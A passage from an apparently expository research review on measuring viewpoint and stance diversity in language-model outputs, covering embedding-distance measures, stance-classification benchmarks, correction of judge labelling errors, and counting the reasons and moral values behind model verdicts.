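| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 68.6 | 48.3 | 80.0 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 63.0 | 26.7 | 78.7 |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2 | 61.1 | 6.3 | 32.8 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 8.2 | 27.4 |

Before retraining, every model did better than chance on natural data. Participants were 15 to 20 percentage points more likely to approve of the fifth of statements closest to their own than of the fifth farthest away. This is the best argument for using embedding distance as a rough guide to viewpoint. In ordinary writing, opponents tend to raise different points in different words, so when a population loses one side of a debate, it also loses that side's vocabulary, and the average distance between statements should fall. It is less clear whether this argument applies to language models. All of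 a model's answers may share one style, whichever side they take, which would weaken the link between wording and stance.

On the hard triplets, the BGE model put the contradicting text closer in almost 94% of cases. Blair and colleagues infer that the apparent preference signal on natural data comes almost entirely from wording and other features that happen to accompany preference. The hard triplets alone aren't enough to establish this, because they set wording against stance about as strongly as possible, and wording could outweigh a moderate stance signal every time. They do show that stance has less influence than wording when the two conflict, which corresponds to a small d² and a large W in the derivation.

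The natural accuracies also have an unknown upper limit because the ratings measure approval, not stance. Someone may reject a clumsy statement of their own opinion, and some participants wrote too little to reveal theirs. GPT-4o classified 913 errors that sentence-T5-XL still made after retraining, attributing 61% to surface similarity, 20.5% to insufficient text from the participant, and 16.9% to subtle differences in values.

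### Training embeddings to follow stance

The retraining uses hard triplets as teaching material. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five opinions on each of 2,000 political and social issues, and GPT-4o rewrote a sample of them in the same two ways as before. Blair and colleagues then adjusted the embedding model to reduce the loss

log(1 + e^(−margin)),

which is large when the contradicting text is closer to the anchor than the agreeing one is. For sentence-T5-XL, 750 triplets and under 20 minutes on one graphics processor were enough.

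Blair and colleagues prove that training on such data favours giving nuisance less weight than ordinary cosine similarity does. The margin is Δ_S + λΔ_T, where λ is the weight on nuisance, and ordinary cosine similarity has λ = 1. If, for texts with any given stance parts, the nuisance margin Δ_T on average favours the contradicting text or is neutral, and is not always neutral, then every λ from 0 up to but not including 1 has a lower expected loss than λ = 1. This is because the loss is a convex function of λ that slopes upward at λ = 0, so it keeps rising up to λ = 1. The upward slope at 0 also means that the lowest loss lies at a negative λ, where the model would count shared wording as evidence of disagreement. To avoid this, they stop training before it converges.

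The gains on hard triplets are large for two of the models, but BGE and all-mpnet still get about 70% of them wrong. The same generator and prompt produced the training and test triplets, though from different source texts. Training on triplets from Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave almost the same accuracy on the GPT-4o test set (80.3%), so the models probably didn't just learn patterns specific to one generator. Natural data is the more independent test, and the improvement there is much smaller, between 0.8 and 3.4 points. Retraining sentence-T5-XL improved predictions for 52% of participants and worsened them for 31%.

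Blair and colleagues tested 25 existing embedding models, including one that other researchers had trained to separate opposing stances and one for retrieving texts that contradict each other. These two scored 58.5% and 57.2% on natural data, below the 65.2% of the unmodified sentence-T5-XL. On the chatbot survey, the stance-aware model was right only 36.4% of the time, well below chance. Evidently, an embedding model trained to detect stance on some topics may fail to detect it on others.

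A more effective fix is to keep the embedding model unchanged and learn which directions of its space matter for one topic. Blair and colleagues fitted a linear map Lᵀ that reduces each embedding to 20 numbers, chosen so that the squared distance |Lᵀψ(a) − Lᵀψ(x)|² between a participant's text a and a statement x predicts the participant's votes. This projection was 77.6% accurate on natural data and 81.1% accurate on hard triplets, although its training data included no hard triplets. A standard embedding must therefore contain a good deal of information about stance that plain cosine similarity obscures. Applying the projection to the retrained model raised accuracy on hard triplets to 87.4% and left accuracy on natural data almost unchanged, at 78.0%.

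A diversity measure needs disagreement to add substantially to the distance between texts, which is harder to achieve than ranking two statements in the right order. In the legal/illegal example, retraining changed the similarities to 0.79 for the contradicting text and 0.81 for the agreeing one. The order is now correct, but the distances are 0.21 and 0.19, so an average over many such pairs would still barely change if a stance were lost. The projection gave similarities of −0.74 and 0.99, and therefore distances of 1.74 and 0.01. One example can't establish how typical these gaps are. Blair and colleagues say that their evaluation concerns rankings and doesn't show whether absolute distances are calibrated. They found that similarity followed participants' ratings on a seven-point scale more closely after both retraining and the projection. On the larger abortion survey, the rank correlation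 rose from 0.42 to 0.54 with retraining and to 0.72 with the projection.

The repairs also improve clustering slightly. Blair and colleagues grouped Remesh participants by the average embedding of their comments, then compared how often people approved of comments from their own cluster and from other clusters. With the standard embedding, approval was 5.6 percentage points higher for comments from their own cluster, and either repair raised this gap to just under 7 points. Clusters in embedding space evidently contain some information about opinion, but people in the same cluster don't necessarily share a viewpoint.

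A practical drawback of using the projection to monitor a language model is that every topic needs its own set of votes, although about 50 labelled triplets per topic were enough to match the retrained model. Anyone who can obtain reliable judgements of who agrees with what could also label the stance of each answer directly and count how many answers take each stance.

When the possible answers are fixed in advance, opinions can be counted without embeddings. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, trained models to consider a question from several roles, such as different stakeholders in a dispute. They used embeddings to choose the roles, making a role more likely to be selected when its cosine similarity to the others was low. But the questions were multiple-choice, so they measured the number of opinions by counting the different options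 chosen. The count rose with the number of roles, with smaller gains after three. A role may be distant from the others because it raises a new subject, yet still choose the same option. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by also prompting the model for roles with conflicting views.

### Embedding opinions instead of whole answers

Another way to reduce W is to remove irrelevant material before computing distances. *More Is Not More* is a careful example. Yao put 100 questions from real chatbot users to seven models and varied two things. The first was how much information the prompt included about the person the model should speak as, in five steps from nothing to a biography of about 150 words. The second was whether the model answered once, answered and then responded to two follow-up prompts, or took part in a discussion among five simulated people.

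Another language model, DeepSeek v3.2, then broke each response into separate opinions, which Yao defined as claims someone could agree or disagree with. It discarded plain facts, practical instructions, self-descriptions and empty hedges such as "it's complex". Yao checked 398 of the extracted opinions by hand and judged 98.2% correct. Repeating the extraction with a different model on 20 questions gave almost the same ranking of set-ups by mean pairwise distance (rank correlation of 0.986).

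Extraction prevents greetings and biographical remarks from passing as diversity, which matters when some prompts contain a biography and others don't. But it can't separate opposite claims. "Assertive women make better leaders" and "assertive women make worse leaders" would both survive extraction, and they differ by one word. Extraction also breaks the link between an opinion and the verdict it supports. A hundred answers that all condemn a friendly lie could yield hundreds of extracted opinions about trust, kindness and respect, with a high mean pairwise distance. That distance would reflect real diversity of reasons, which is part of viewpoint diversity, but it wouldn't measure the balance of stances.

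To check that the results didn't depend on the embedding model, Yao repeated the measurement with two others on output from two of the seven chat models. The new rankings of set-ups correlated with the original ones at 0.88 to 0.96. Comparisons on individual questions were less stable, with correlations from 0.67 to 0.78.

These figures show that mean pairwise distance is reliable, in that different embedding models give similar results. They don't show that it responds to stance, because the models may share a weakness. On the hard triplets of Blair and colleagues, BGE-large was wrong 93.7% of the time and all-mpnet 91.8%, so they must have agreed on the wrong answer for at least 85% of the triplets. Yao's three embedding models are all general-purpose, and the usual semantic training would leave them with similar weaknesses. The main one, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, was right on 59.3%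 of Blair and colleagues' natural triplets.

Human judgement would be better evidence, and Yao collected a small amount. Twenty-seven people compared pairs of responses to the same question and chose the one with the broader range of substantively different viewpoints. One response came from a model that was given only its character's occupation, and the other from a model that was also given the character's name, age, race, gender and location. In 84 judgements, raters picked the occupation-only response 38% of the time and the more detailed character's response 29% of the time, and mostly called the rest equal. This agrees with the embedding result that demographic detail doesn't reliably add diversity, but the difference was not statistically significant, and two raters of the same pair gave the same answer only 52% of the time.

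In a second comparison, people again tended to prefer the occupation-only response over one from a character with a full biography (44% against 27%), though this difference wasn't significant either. For most of the models, mean pairwise distance had been higher with full biographies. Yao suggests that the raters followed their instruction not to count biographical detail as a new viewpoint, whereas such detail raises W. Because the raters compared single responses rather than whole sets, Yao treats the result as limited support for one finding and explicitly not as a validation of mean pairwise distance.

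The most informative result on the blind spot comes from a further experiment in which Yao varied the instructions for the group discussions. After a shared first round, the simulated participants received either a neutral prompt, a request to seek agreement, or a request to bring out real differences and counterarguments. The request for agreement lowered the mean pairwise distance from 0.723 to 0.690, so the measure responds to at least some kinds of convergence. The request for disagreement produced many more opinions, about 120 per question compared with 72, but the distance was 0.716, slightly lower than under the neutral prompt. The cluster count and the Vendi score didn't rise either.

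Yao's explanation is that a rebuttal stays on the topic of the claim it rebuts. This is consistent with opposite opinions lying close together in embedding space, in which case the participants may have disagreed more without this showing in any of the three scores. But they may instead have ignored the instruction and argued the same positions at greater length. The embeddings fit both explanations, and deciding between them would require labelling which side each opinion takes.

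## Classifying the stance of generated text

Labelling the stance of each answer gives the share of answers that take each position, which is used to calculate the effective number of positions. If a position disappears, its share falls to zero. The quality of the prompts and of the labels, whether from a person or a classifier, limits how reliable the results are.

### From prompts to shares

Researchers choose contested propositions, write prompts like those that real users send, sample many answers, label the stance of each, and calculate the share of answers that take each stance. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) did this on a very large scale in *IssueBench*. They started from 1.77 million opening messages from people to chatbots, used GPT-4 to pick out about 32,000 on political matters, and grouped these by embedding. After discarding spam and other unsuitable groups, they had 212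 issues. They phrased each issue neutrally ("capitalism"), positively ("capitalism being good") and negatively ("capitalism being bad").

To make the prompt templates, annotators took real requests for writing help and replaced the topic with a blank. They kept the spelling mistakes, so one of the 3,916 templates begins "write me a poeem about". The experiments used 1,000 of the templates. Eight models each wrote five answers to every combination of template, issue and framing at temperature 1. This gave 5,000 texts per model for each issue and framing, and 25.4 million texts in total.

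A judge is a language model prompted to label texts. The judge here, Llama-3.1 70B, chose among six labels. The table also gives the share of each label in 500 answers that Röttger and colleagues labelled by hand.

| Label | Meaning | Share of hand-labelled answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, only pro | No mention of opposing views | 27.4% |
| 2, mostly pro | About 90% favourable, with a small mention of the other side | 12.6% |
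| 3, neutral or ambivalent | Neutral description, or a rough balance of pros and cons | 18.6% |
| 4, mostly con | About 90% unfavourable, with a small mention of the other side | 11.2% |
| 5, only con | No mention of opposing views | 18.2% |
| Refusal | The model declines to write the text | 12.0% |

With neutral prompts, at least half of each model's answers had the same stance label on at least 156 of the 212 issues. For GPT-4o-mini, this was true of 180 issues. It was neutral on 69 of them and took a side on 111. It wrote negatively about domestic violence and the Holocaust, as one would hope, but it also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language and cuts in carbon emissions, on which Americans are divided. On the 20 issues for which Röttger and colleagues had data on US voters, all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

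A 50% threshold is a weak test for loss of viewpoints. A model that splits 50/25/25 between three positions and a unanimous model both meet it, though their effective numbers of positions are 2.83 and 1. The similarity between models is more worrying. Röttger and colleagues measured the difference between two models' shares on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, and the average over the issues was at most 0.02 for every pair. A user who asked a second model for another opinion would usually have got the same one. The clearest exceptions were two issues in Chinese politics, where Qwen was more neutral or more favourable than the rest. Qwen was the only model developed mainly in China. All eight models date from 2024, so the finding may not hold for current ones.

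The positive and negative prompts test steerability. GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly favourable texts on 167 issues when asked to, and mostly unfavourable texts on 197. The more often it wrote "only pro" answers to neutral prompts on an issue, the less often it wrote "only con" answers to negative prompts (correlation −0.65 across issues). This suggests that a position that disappears from a model's answers to neutral prompts may also become harder to get on request, although comparing issues can't show how answers on a single issue would change over time.

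### The Swedish election study

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. They took 97 policy propositions from websites that match voters with parties, added 10 of their own, and combined them with 77 translated templates and the three framings. Six models received 148,302 prompts in total and returned 146,350 usable texts. The other 1,952 were blank. DeepSeek V4 Pro returned 1,720 of the blanks, nearly always because it had reached the length limit.

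Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the texts with the same six labels. The table shows the number of propositions, out of 107, for which at least half of a model's answers to neutral prompts received the same label.

| Model | Only or mostly pro | Neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 70 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 53 |
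| GPT Chat Latest | 7 | 77 | 84 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 59 |

GPT usually wrote balanced texts, while Grok and DeepSeek tended to support whatever the proposition said. Grok also took different positions from the other models, particularly on migration, crime and gender. All six models' positions were numerically closest to those of the Social Democrats, but no difference in distance between parties was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

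These figures are provisional. Bruinsma and colleagues published the study before two people had finished independently labelling 540 texts, so the judge's accuracy on Swedish text is unknown. A different judge's accuracy on English text is a poor substitute. The researchers also sent each prompt only once, at temperature 0, so the shares show how stance varies between writing tasks, not between repeated answers to the same request.

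### Neutral answers and refusals

Many studies reduce the labels to an average. Bruinsma and colleagues score them from +2 for "only pro" to −2 for "only con" and leave out refusals. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 "only pro" texts, 1 "mostly pro", 25 neutral, 17 "mostly con" and 20 "only con", and refused three times. Its score is

(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46.

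A model that wrote 40 neutral texts and 34 "mostly con" ones would get the same score, even though none of its texts supported the proposition. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that a score near zero can likewise mean either that the texts are neutral or that opposing texts cancel out. Measuring diversity therefore requires the share of texts taking each position, because the average shows only which way they lean overall.

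The results also depend on how finely the scale divides stances. If 40% of a model's texts are "only pro" and 40% are "mostly pro", no label reaches half, so the model counts as having no clear tendency even though 80% of its texts are on one side. The neutral label, by contrast, is too broad, since it covers both texts that describe an issue without evaluating it and texts that argue both sides at length. A model that switched from arguing both sides to plain description would lose much of its viewpoint diversity, but the share of texts under each label wouldn't change.

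Researchers can leave refusals out, count them as a separate category, or count them as a position. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025), a test of consistency, counted them as a position. Models received pairs of prompts that took opposite sides of a controversy, and a judge scored the agreement between the two answers from −2 to 2. A pair of refusals received the top score and a single refusal received 0, so a model that refused everything would be scored as perfectly consistent. This rule matters in practice because models refuse at very different rates. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 30% of the prompts, while GPT-5-chat refused 0.06%.

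When measuring diversity, it is best to report the shares of each position both with and without refusals. Suppose a model argues for a proposition in 45% of its answers, argues against it in 45%, and refuses in 10%. After further training, it refuses in 80% and splits the rest evenly. Without refusals, the effective number of positions is 2 both before and after the training, although most users no longer see either position. If refusals count as a category, the number falls from 2.58 to 1.89. But a model that refused half the time and otherwise always took the same side would also score 2 if refusals were counted, even though it expressed only one position.

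### Question format and wording

Multiple-choice questions need no judge, because the model's answer is already the label, but that answer may not match what the model writes freely. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) put 89 political statements to eleven models with ten different introductions. One introduction asked for a rating from 1 to 5, and the others allowed free text. For eight of the models, the political leaning calculated from the ratings was far from the average for the other introductions. One model moved right and another left, so no simple adjustment would remove the shift. The models were of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation, and newer ones may be more stable, but the result is a good reason to collect free text when studying what users will read.

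Wording can also change the position a model appears to hold. Faulborn and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 agreed both that people who refuse work shouldn't expect society's support and that government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for. To detect this tendency to agree, they had GPT-4 write a paraphrase and a political opposite of every statement. A model that agrees with both a statement and its opposite gets a leaning of zero.

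The Swedish results show signs of the same problem. Apart from Grok, the models averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, two politically opposed proposals. No model mostly opposed any of the 107 propositions. Bruinsma and colleagues warn that the choice and wording of propositions may explain this. Their example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which supports their suspicion because a model that follows it will argue for the euro even if it would otherwise argue against it.

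IssueBench avoids the problem by naming topics instead of making claims, but its topics also differ in form. The five on which GPT-4o-mini was most neutral include "the ethics of abortion" and "the societal impact of AI", which have no obvious "pro" side. The five it favoured most include "helping the homeless" and "the reduction of carbon emissions", which name something to be done. Some of the apparent difference in opinion may therefore come from how the topics are phrased.

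A reasonable precaution is to use several wordings and tabulate the answers to each separately before pooling them. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used six versions of each of 239 statements, including a negation and an inversion. They combined each version with 12 sets of instructions and drew 30 samples per combination. This gives 2,160 answers per statement, enough to separate variety within a wording from variety between wordings.

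### Checking the labels against human judgement

Researchers validate a judge by comparing its labels with human labels. They usually report the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (of the texts given a label, the share that should have it) and recall (of the texts that should have a label, the share given it). Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all labels, with rare and common labels weighted equally.

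To classify stance in IssueBench, Röttger and colleagues tried 13 models with eight prompts each. The best combination had a macro F1 of 0.77 on the 500 hand-labelled answers. With a worse prompt, the same model scored only 0.62, and an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family never exceeded 0.55. Most of the errors confused "only" with "mostly", and merging those labels raised the best score to 0.88. The best combination almost never mistook a text in favour for one against. This is reassuring because the printed prompt contains a mistake. It describes a typical "mostly con" text but calls it a core example of label 2, which means "mostly pro". The scores are probably a little too high, since Röttger and colleagues used the same answers to choose the best of the 104 combinations and to measure its performance.

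Ceron and colleagues used a language model as a judge to measure political content in training data. Stances in the data correlated strongly with those of the models trained on it (0.88 across eight policy issues), so the accuracy of the labels matters. Two people labelled 200 documents as supporting, opposing or neutral on each issue. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.48 on restrictive financial policy to 0.89 on environmental protection. Both candidate judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6-27B, reached a macro F1 of 0.81. Qwen's precision ranged from 69% on law and order to 85% on environmental protection. GPT's ranged from 69% to 86%, and Ceron and colleagues went on to use GPT.

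An average F1 can therefore hide an issue on which almost a third of the labels are wrong. The figures for single issues are also imprecise, because most documents were neutral and only 26 to 68 per issue took a side. These figures may not apply to chatbot answers, which differ in style from web pages.

General-purpose classifiers can be poor at identifying stance. Faulborn and colleagues first tried BART-Large, a model trained to recognise whether one sentence implies another, without any examples from their own data. It performed poorly against hand labels, so they fine-tuned it on 1,320 hand-labelled answers and accepted only labels with a confidence of at least 0.9. Macro F1 roughly doubled, to 0.93, and about five times as many answers passed the threshold. About a third of the answers were still discarded, and these are unlikely to be a random sample. If the model being tested expresses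 its minority position more hesitantly than its usual one, the threshold will remove a larger share of the minority answers, and the remaining answers will look too uniform.

Accuracy falls further on difficult texts. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.63 between the average of three judges and the average of three people on 100 answers from the condition in which the judges agreed least. Gupta and colleagues built pairs of answers meant to agree or to conflict, and had people check 50 of each. The judge's average was 81.5 out of 100 on the agreeing pairs, where the human raters averaged 99, and 8.1 on the conflicting pairs, where they averaged 3. Errors of this kind pull scores at both ends of a scale toward the middle, so models look more alike than they are.

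### Whether a judge's own leaning affects its labels

Judges are language models with political leanings of their own, which could affect whether they label a text neutral or partisan. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) treats a judge's leaning as inseparable from its labels, and combines the votes of three judges developed in China, the EU and the US. The judges agreed least about texts on Russia and Ukraine, where the Chinese model, DeepSeek, deviated most from the other two. National leanings could explain this, but a judge may also deviate because the texts on a topic are hard to classify.

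*PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges, which its own tests had placed on the right, on the left and near the centre. They agreed closely (kappa 0.84 to 0.91), so their differences in leaning had little effect on the scores. The judges also scored three control texts on a scale where positive means left. The left-leaning text averaged 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3, and the balanced one 15.5. The judges may share a bias that makes a balanced text look left-wing, in which case their agreement would not show that they are accurate, or the balanced text may really have leaned slightly left. One text of each kind is not enough to tell which.

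The best evidence against serious bias in the judge comes from *Poli-Bias* (2026), which measures whether models treat countries in a conflict differently. *Poli-Bias* used Claude Opus 4.5 as its main judge, then rescored all the answers with GLM-4.7, a model from another family, and got consistent rankings. Hiding the countries' names from the judge changed the scores only slightly. This removes the cue that a biased judge would respond to, though other details may still reveal which country is which.

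The evidence suggests that a judge's leaning affects the ranking of models less than it affects which answers count as neutral, and therefore the share of answers assigned to each stance. The leaning may also matter when a judge labels answers from its own model family. Llama-3.1 70B labelled its own answers in IssueBench, and one Gemini model labelled another's in the Swedish study. *Poli-Bias* and *Templated or fully synthetic?* both avoided such overlaps.

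### How labelling errors distort rare positions

A judge that is accurate overall can still be badly wrong about a rare position. Take one position and call an answer positive if it expresses that position. The judge's sensitivity is the share of positive answers that it labels as positive, and its specificity is the share of other answers that it labels as something else. With a true share θ, sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀, the judge reports a share of

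p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

The first term counts the positive answers that it finds and the second counts its false alarms. Suppose that sensitivity is 0.85 and specificity 0.97. These are realistic values for a good judge: *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured 0.87 and 0.97 for GPT-5.4 on a different task, deciding whether two comments on a scientific paper make a similar point. If 2% of answers express the position, the judge reports

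0.85 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98 = 0.017 + 0.029 = 4.6%.

If no outputs take the position, the classifier still reports a share of 3.0%. So when the position disappears completely, the reported share only falls from 4.6% to 3.0%, and anyone who took these figures literally would conclude that the position had survived.

In the first case, where 2% of answers are truly positive, 63% of the answers that the judge labels as positive are false alarms, so its precision is 37%. If half of all answers were positive, its precision would be 97%. With the same error rates, its F1 score for this label would be 0.51 at a true share of 2% and 0.90 at 50%. An F1 score from a validation set with many answers on each side, like the one for IssueBench, is therefore a poor guide to performance on a rare position.

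If the error rates are known, one can undo the distortion. Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀), and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

A reported 4.6% (0.0464 before rounding) then becomes 0.0164/0.82, or 2%, and a reported 3% becomes zero. This correction is the 1978 Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in this way, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it, with error rates estimated from a calibration set of texts that people have also labelled.

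*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is small. If the denominator is 0, the judge labels answers positive equally often whether or not they are positive, so its labels contain no information. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.55, the denominator is 0.10, and an error of one percentage point in the reported share becomes ten points in the corrected share. With the values used above, the same error becomes only 1.2 points.

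Uncertainty about specificity can make the corrected share of a rare position unreliable even when the denominator is large. The calibration set for GPT-5.4 contained 94 pairs of comments that were not similar, and the judge was right about 91 of them. The standard error of that specificity is 1.8 percentage points, which becomes about 2.1 points in a corrected share near 2%. A calibration set of this size is too small to distinguish 2% from zero. Reducing the standard error of the corrected share to half a point, with a specificity of 0.97, would require about 1,660 hand-labelled answers that don't express the position. The corrected share can also be negative, in which case the sensible estimate is zero.

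The correction also assumes that error rates measured on one set of texts apply to another. Suppose that repeated training makes a model's prose more formulaic, and the judge's specificity rises from 0.97 to 0.98. If the true share stays at 2%, the reported share falls from 4.6% to 3.7%. Correcting this with the old error rates gives 0.8%, so more than half of the minority position would seem to have disappeared. Specificity can also change when the mix of majority positions changes. A judge that rarely confuses "pro" with "con" but sometimes mistakes neutral texts for "con" will wrongly label more texts "con" as neutral texts become more common.

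One alternative is to label a sample from every model or round by hand. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes an estimator, PPI++, that starts from the human-labelled share in such a sample and adjusts it:

θ = human share in the sample + λ × (judge's share in all answers − judge's share in the sample).

The weight λ depends on how useful the judge is. At λ = 0 the judge has no influence, so a bad judge wastes effort but doesn't push the estimate to extreme values. However, someone must label new answers for each model, whereas Rogan–Gladen error rates can be reused for several models if they hold across those models.

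### How many answers to collect

Even a perfect judge can't label a position that never appears in the sample. As in the earlier example of a batch of 20, the chance that n independent answers all miss a position with share s is (1 − s)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this must be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − s).

For a 2% position, the right-hand side is 148.3, so one needs 149 answers. The number is 29 for a 10% position and 299 for a 1% position. The Swedish study has at most 77 answers per model, proposition and framing, so it would miss a 2% position about 21% of the time. IssueBench has an ample 5,000 answers per issue, but only five per prompt. Those five would include a 2% position less than 10% of the time, so they are little help in measuring how much answers to one user's request would vary.

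The sample must also be larger to allow for positive answers that an imperfect judge misses. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 detects a 2% position in only 1.7% of answers, which raises the number of answers needed from 149 to 175. It would label about eight of those 175 as positive, three correctly and five incorrectly. A person can read eight answers in a few minutes and determine whether the position is still there.

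Relying on the judge's shares alone requires many more answers. Even if the judge's error rates were known exactly and stayed the same, an 80% chance of detecting the fall from a reported 4.6% to 3.0% at the usual 5% significance level would require about 2,100 answers before the change and another 2,100 after it.

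## Counting the reasons and moral values behind a stance

The shares of each stance can stay the same while the reasons behind them become less varied. Suppose further training leaves the verdicts on the lying question at 60% "wrong", 30% "it depends" and 10% "permissible". Before training, the reasons given for "wrong" are trust (40%), the friend's chance to improve (30%), a duty of honesty (20%) and the risk of being found out (10%). Afterwards, the only reason given is trust. Each of the other two verdicts also has four reasons, split in the same proportions, before training and only one afterwards.

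The effective number of positions is 2.45 before and after, so even a perfect stance classifier would detect no change. Within each position, the effective number of reasons falls from 3.60 to 1. If each combination of position and reason counts as a separate viewpoint, the effective number of viewpoints is the product of these two numbers, which falls from 8.8 to 2.45.

Real text shows a similar pattern. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compares essays by people and models on the same debate questions. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the supporting arguments were unique in the human essays and 9.1% in the model essays. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), five models matched the human annotators' majority verdict in 80% to 89% of cases. But on questions about duties, the principles the models chose to justify their verdicts overlapped with the annotators' choices by only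 0.235 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Counting reasons requires deciding when two of them are the same. Researchers have done this by grouping keywords, assigning moral values from a fixed list, and testing whether claims imply one another.

### Criteria words

In *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?*, Hayati, Lee and colleagues (2023) proposed perspective diversity as separate from diversity of wording or meaning. They gave a model a statement, such as "You are expected to do what you are told", and asked for many opinions on it. Each opinion had a stance, a reason and a few criteria words that summed up what mattered to the person holding it, such as "teamwork" and "goals" for one opinion in favour. GPT-4 then grouped criteria words with similar meanings, such as "joy" and "happiness", and the score was the number of groups.

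To look for a limit, they started from one opinion and kept asking for more, up to 20 per statement.

| Task | Median number of clusters | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms | 8 agreeing, 7 disagreeing | 17 and 16 |
| Claims from an online debate forum | 7 agreeing, 7 disagreeing | 17 and 14 |
| Whether a text is hate speech | 4 for "hate", 5 for "not hate" | 14 and 16 |
| Continuing a story | 20 | 47 |

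Two people checked 1,159 of the clusters and on average accepted 81% of them as groups of similar words. This check finds words that GPT-4 wrongly put together, but not clusters it should have merged. In one opinion, GPT-4 praised hard work for building resilience, determination and hardiness, and listed all three as criteria. Most readers would probably call these one reason, but they add three to the count if they end up in separate clusters.

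Crowdworkers also wrote opinions on some of the statements, and GPT-4 extracted criteria words from their texts. On social norms, the human opinions averaged 9.2 clusters in favour and 10.0 against, compared with 8.1 and 7.9 for GPT-4's own. The human figures combine several people's opinions. One person usually produced fewer clusters than GPT-4, but two or more often matched or exceeded it. Hayati and colleagues note that the extraction may favour words that GPT-4 often uses.

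Their main prompting experiment tested whether asking for criteria makes a model's opinions more diverse. Answers to a plain prompt have no criteria words to count, so the experiment used the mean pairwise distance between embeddings of the reasons instead of these clusters. Asking for criteria raised the distance from 0.195 to 0.267 for GPT-3 on social norms, but only from 0.388 to 0.392 for GPT-4. The evidence that criteria help therefore depends on a measure that can place opposite opinions close together.

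The cluster count also measures capacity, because the prompt asks for as many opinions as possible. A model may list eight reasons on request and still give the same one in every ordinary answer. In the invented example, the count could be as high after training as before.

### Values in moral judgements

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) counted the values that appear when a model gives a verdict and explains it. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each post as a neutral account, and the researchers kept only the 7.2% of posts that the model never identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements, an average of 32 each. Ten models judged each dilemma as many times as people had, giving a short rationale each time.

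A classifier called Value Kaleidoscope found 3,783 different value expressions in the human and model rationales. Many were specific, such as a brother's emotional well-being. Russo and colleagues embedded the expressions, grouped them into 73 clusters and had GPT-4o-mini name each one. Five annotators then merged and corrected the clusters, which left 60 values.

Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models. But the ten most common values made up 81.6% of models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. By a rough calculation from these shares, the effective number of values over all dilemmas together is at least 39 for people and at most about 18 for models, no matter how the remaining mentions are divided among the other 50 values.

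The difference between people and models is smaller within a single dilemma. The average normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. If the normalisation divides by ln 60, the maximum for 60 values, these averages correspond to effective numbers of values of about 10.3 and 6.6. Much of the variety across the whole dataset must come from different dilemmas raising different values, and a person asking about one dilemma would not see that variety.

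Russo and colleagues also sorted the dilemmas into five groups of almost equal size, according to how many people agreed with the majority verdict. Human entropy was higher than model entropy in every group, and the gap was widest where people disagreed most.

At least part of that pattern may come from lost stances. On the most divisive dilemmas, even the best models often gave a single verdict, usually "acceptable". A model that never condemns an action gives no reasons for condemning it, and the entropy is calculated over the values behind both verdicts together. Calculating it separately for each verdict would show whether the range of reasons had also narrowed.

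Another weakness of the comparison is that the human commenters replied to the original posts, while the models read versions abstracted by GPT-4o-mini. A detail that GPT-4o-mini removed may have led a commenter to mention a value that the models had no reason to mention. Having models judge a sample of the original posts would show how much this matters, though the models might then recall the forum's verdicts.

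### Claims grouped by meaning

A third method groups claims by what they imply, so it doesn't need a list of values or keywords. Wright and colleagues used it and found that newer models generally make more diverse factual claims. They put each topic into 200 prompt templates, such as "write me an essay about {topic}", and collected 1.7 million responses. They then used Llama-3.1 70B to split the responses, three sentences at a time, into 70 million short claims.

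A smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, then compared the claims. A claim joined a cluster if it and some claim already in the cluster implied each other. Comparing every pair would have taken far too long, so the program checked each claim only against the six most similar ones in embedding space. In a trial with ten neighbours, 98.4% of the matches were among the six most similar.

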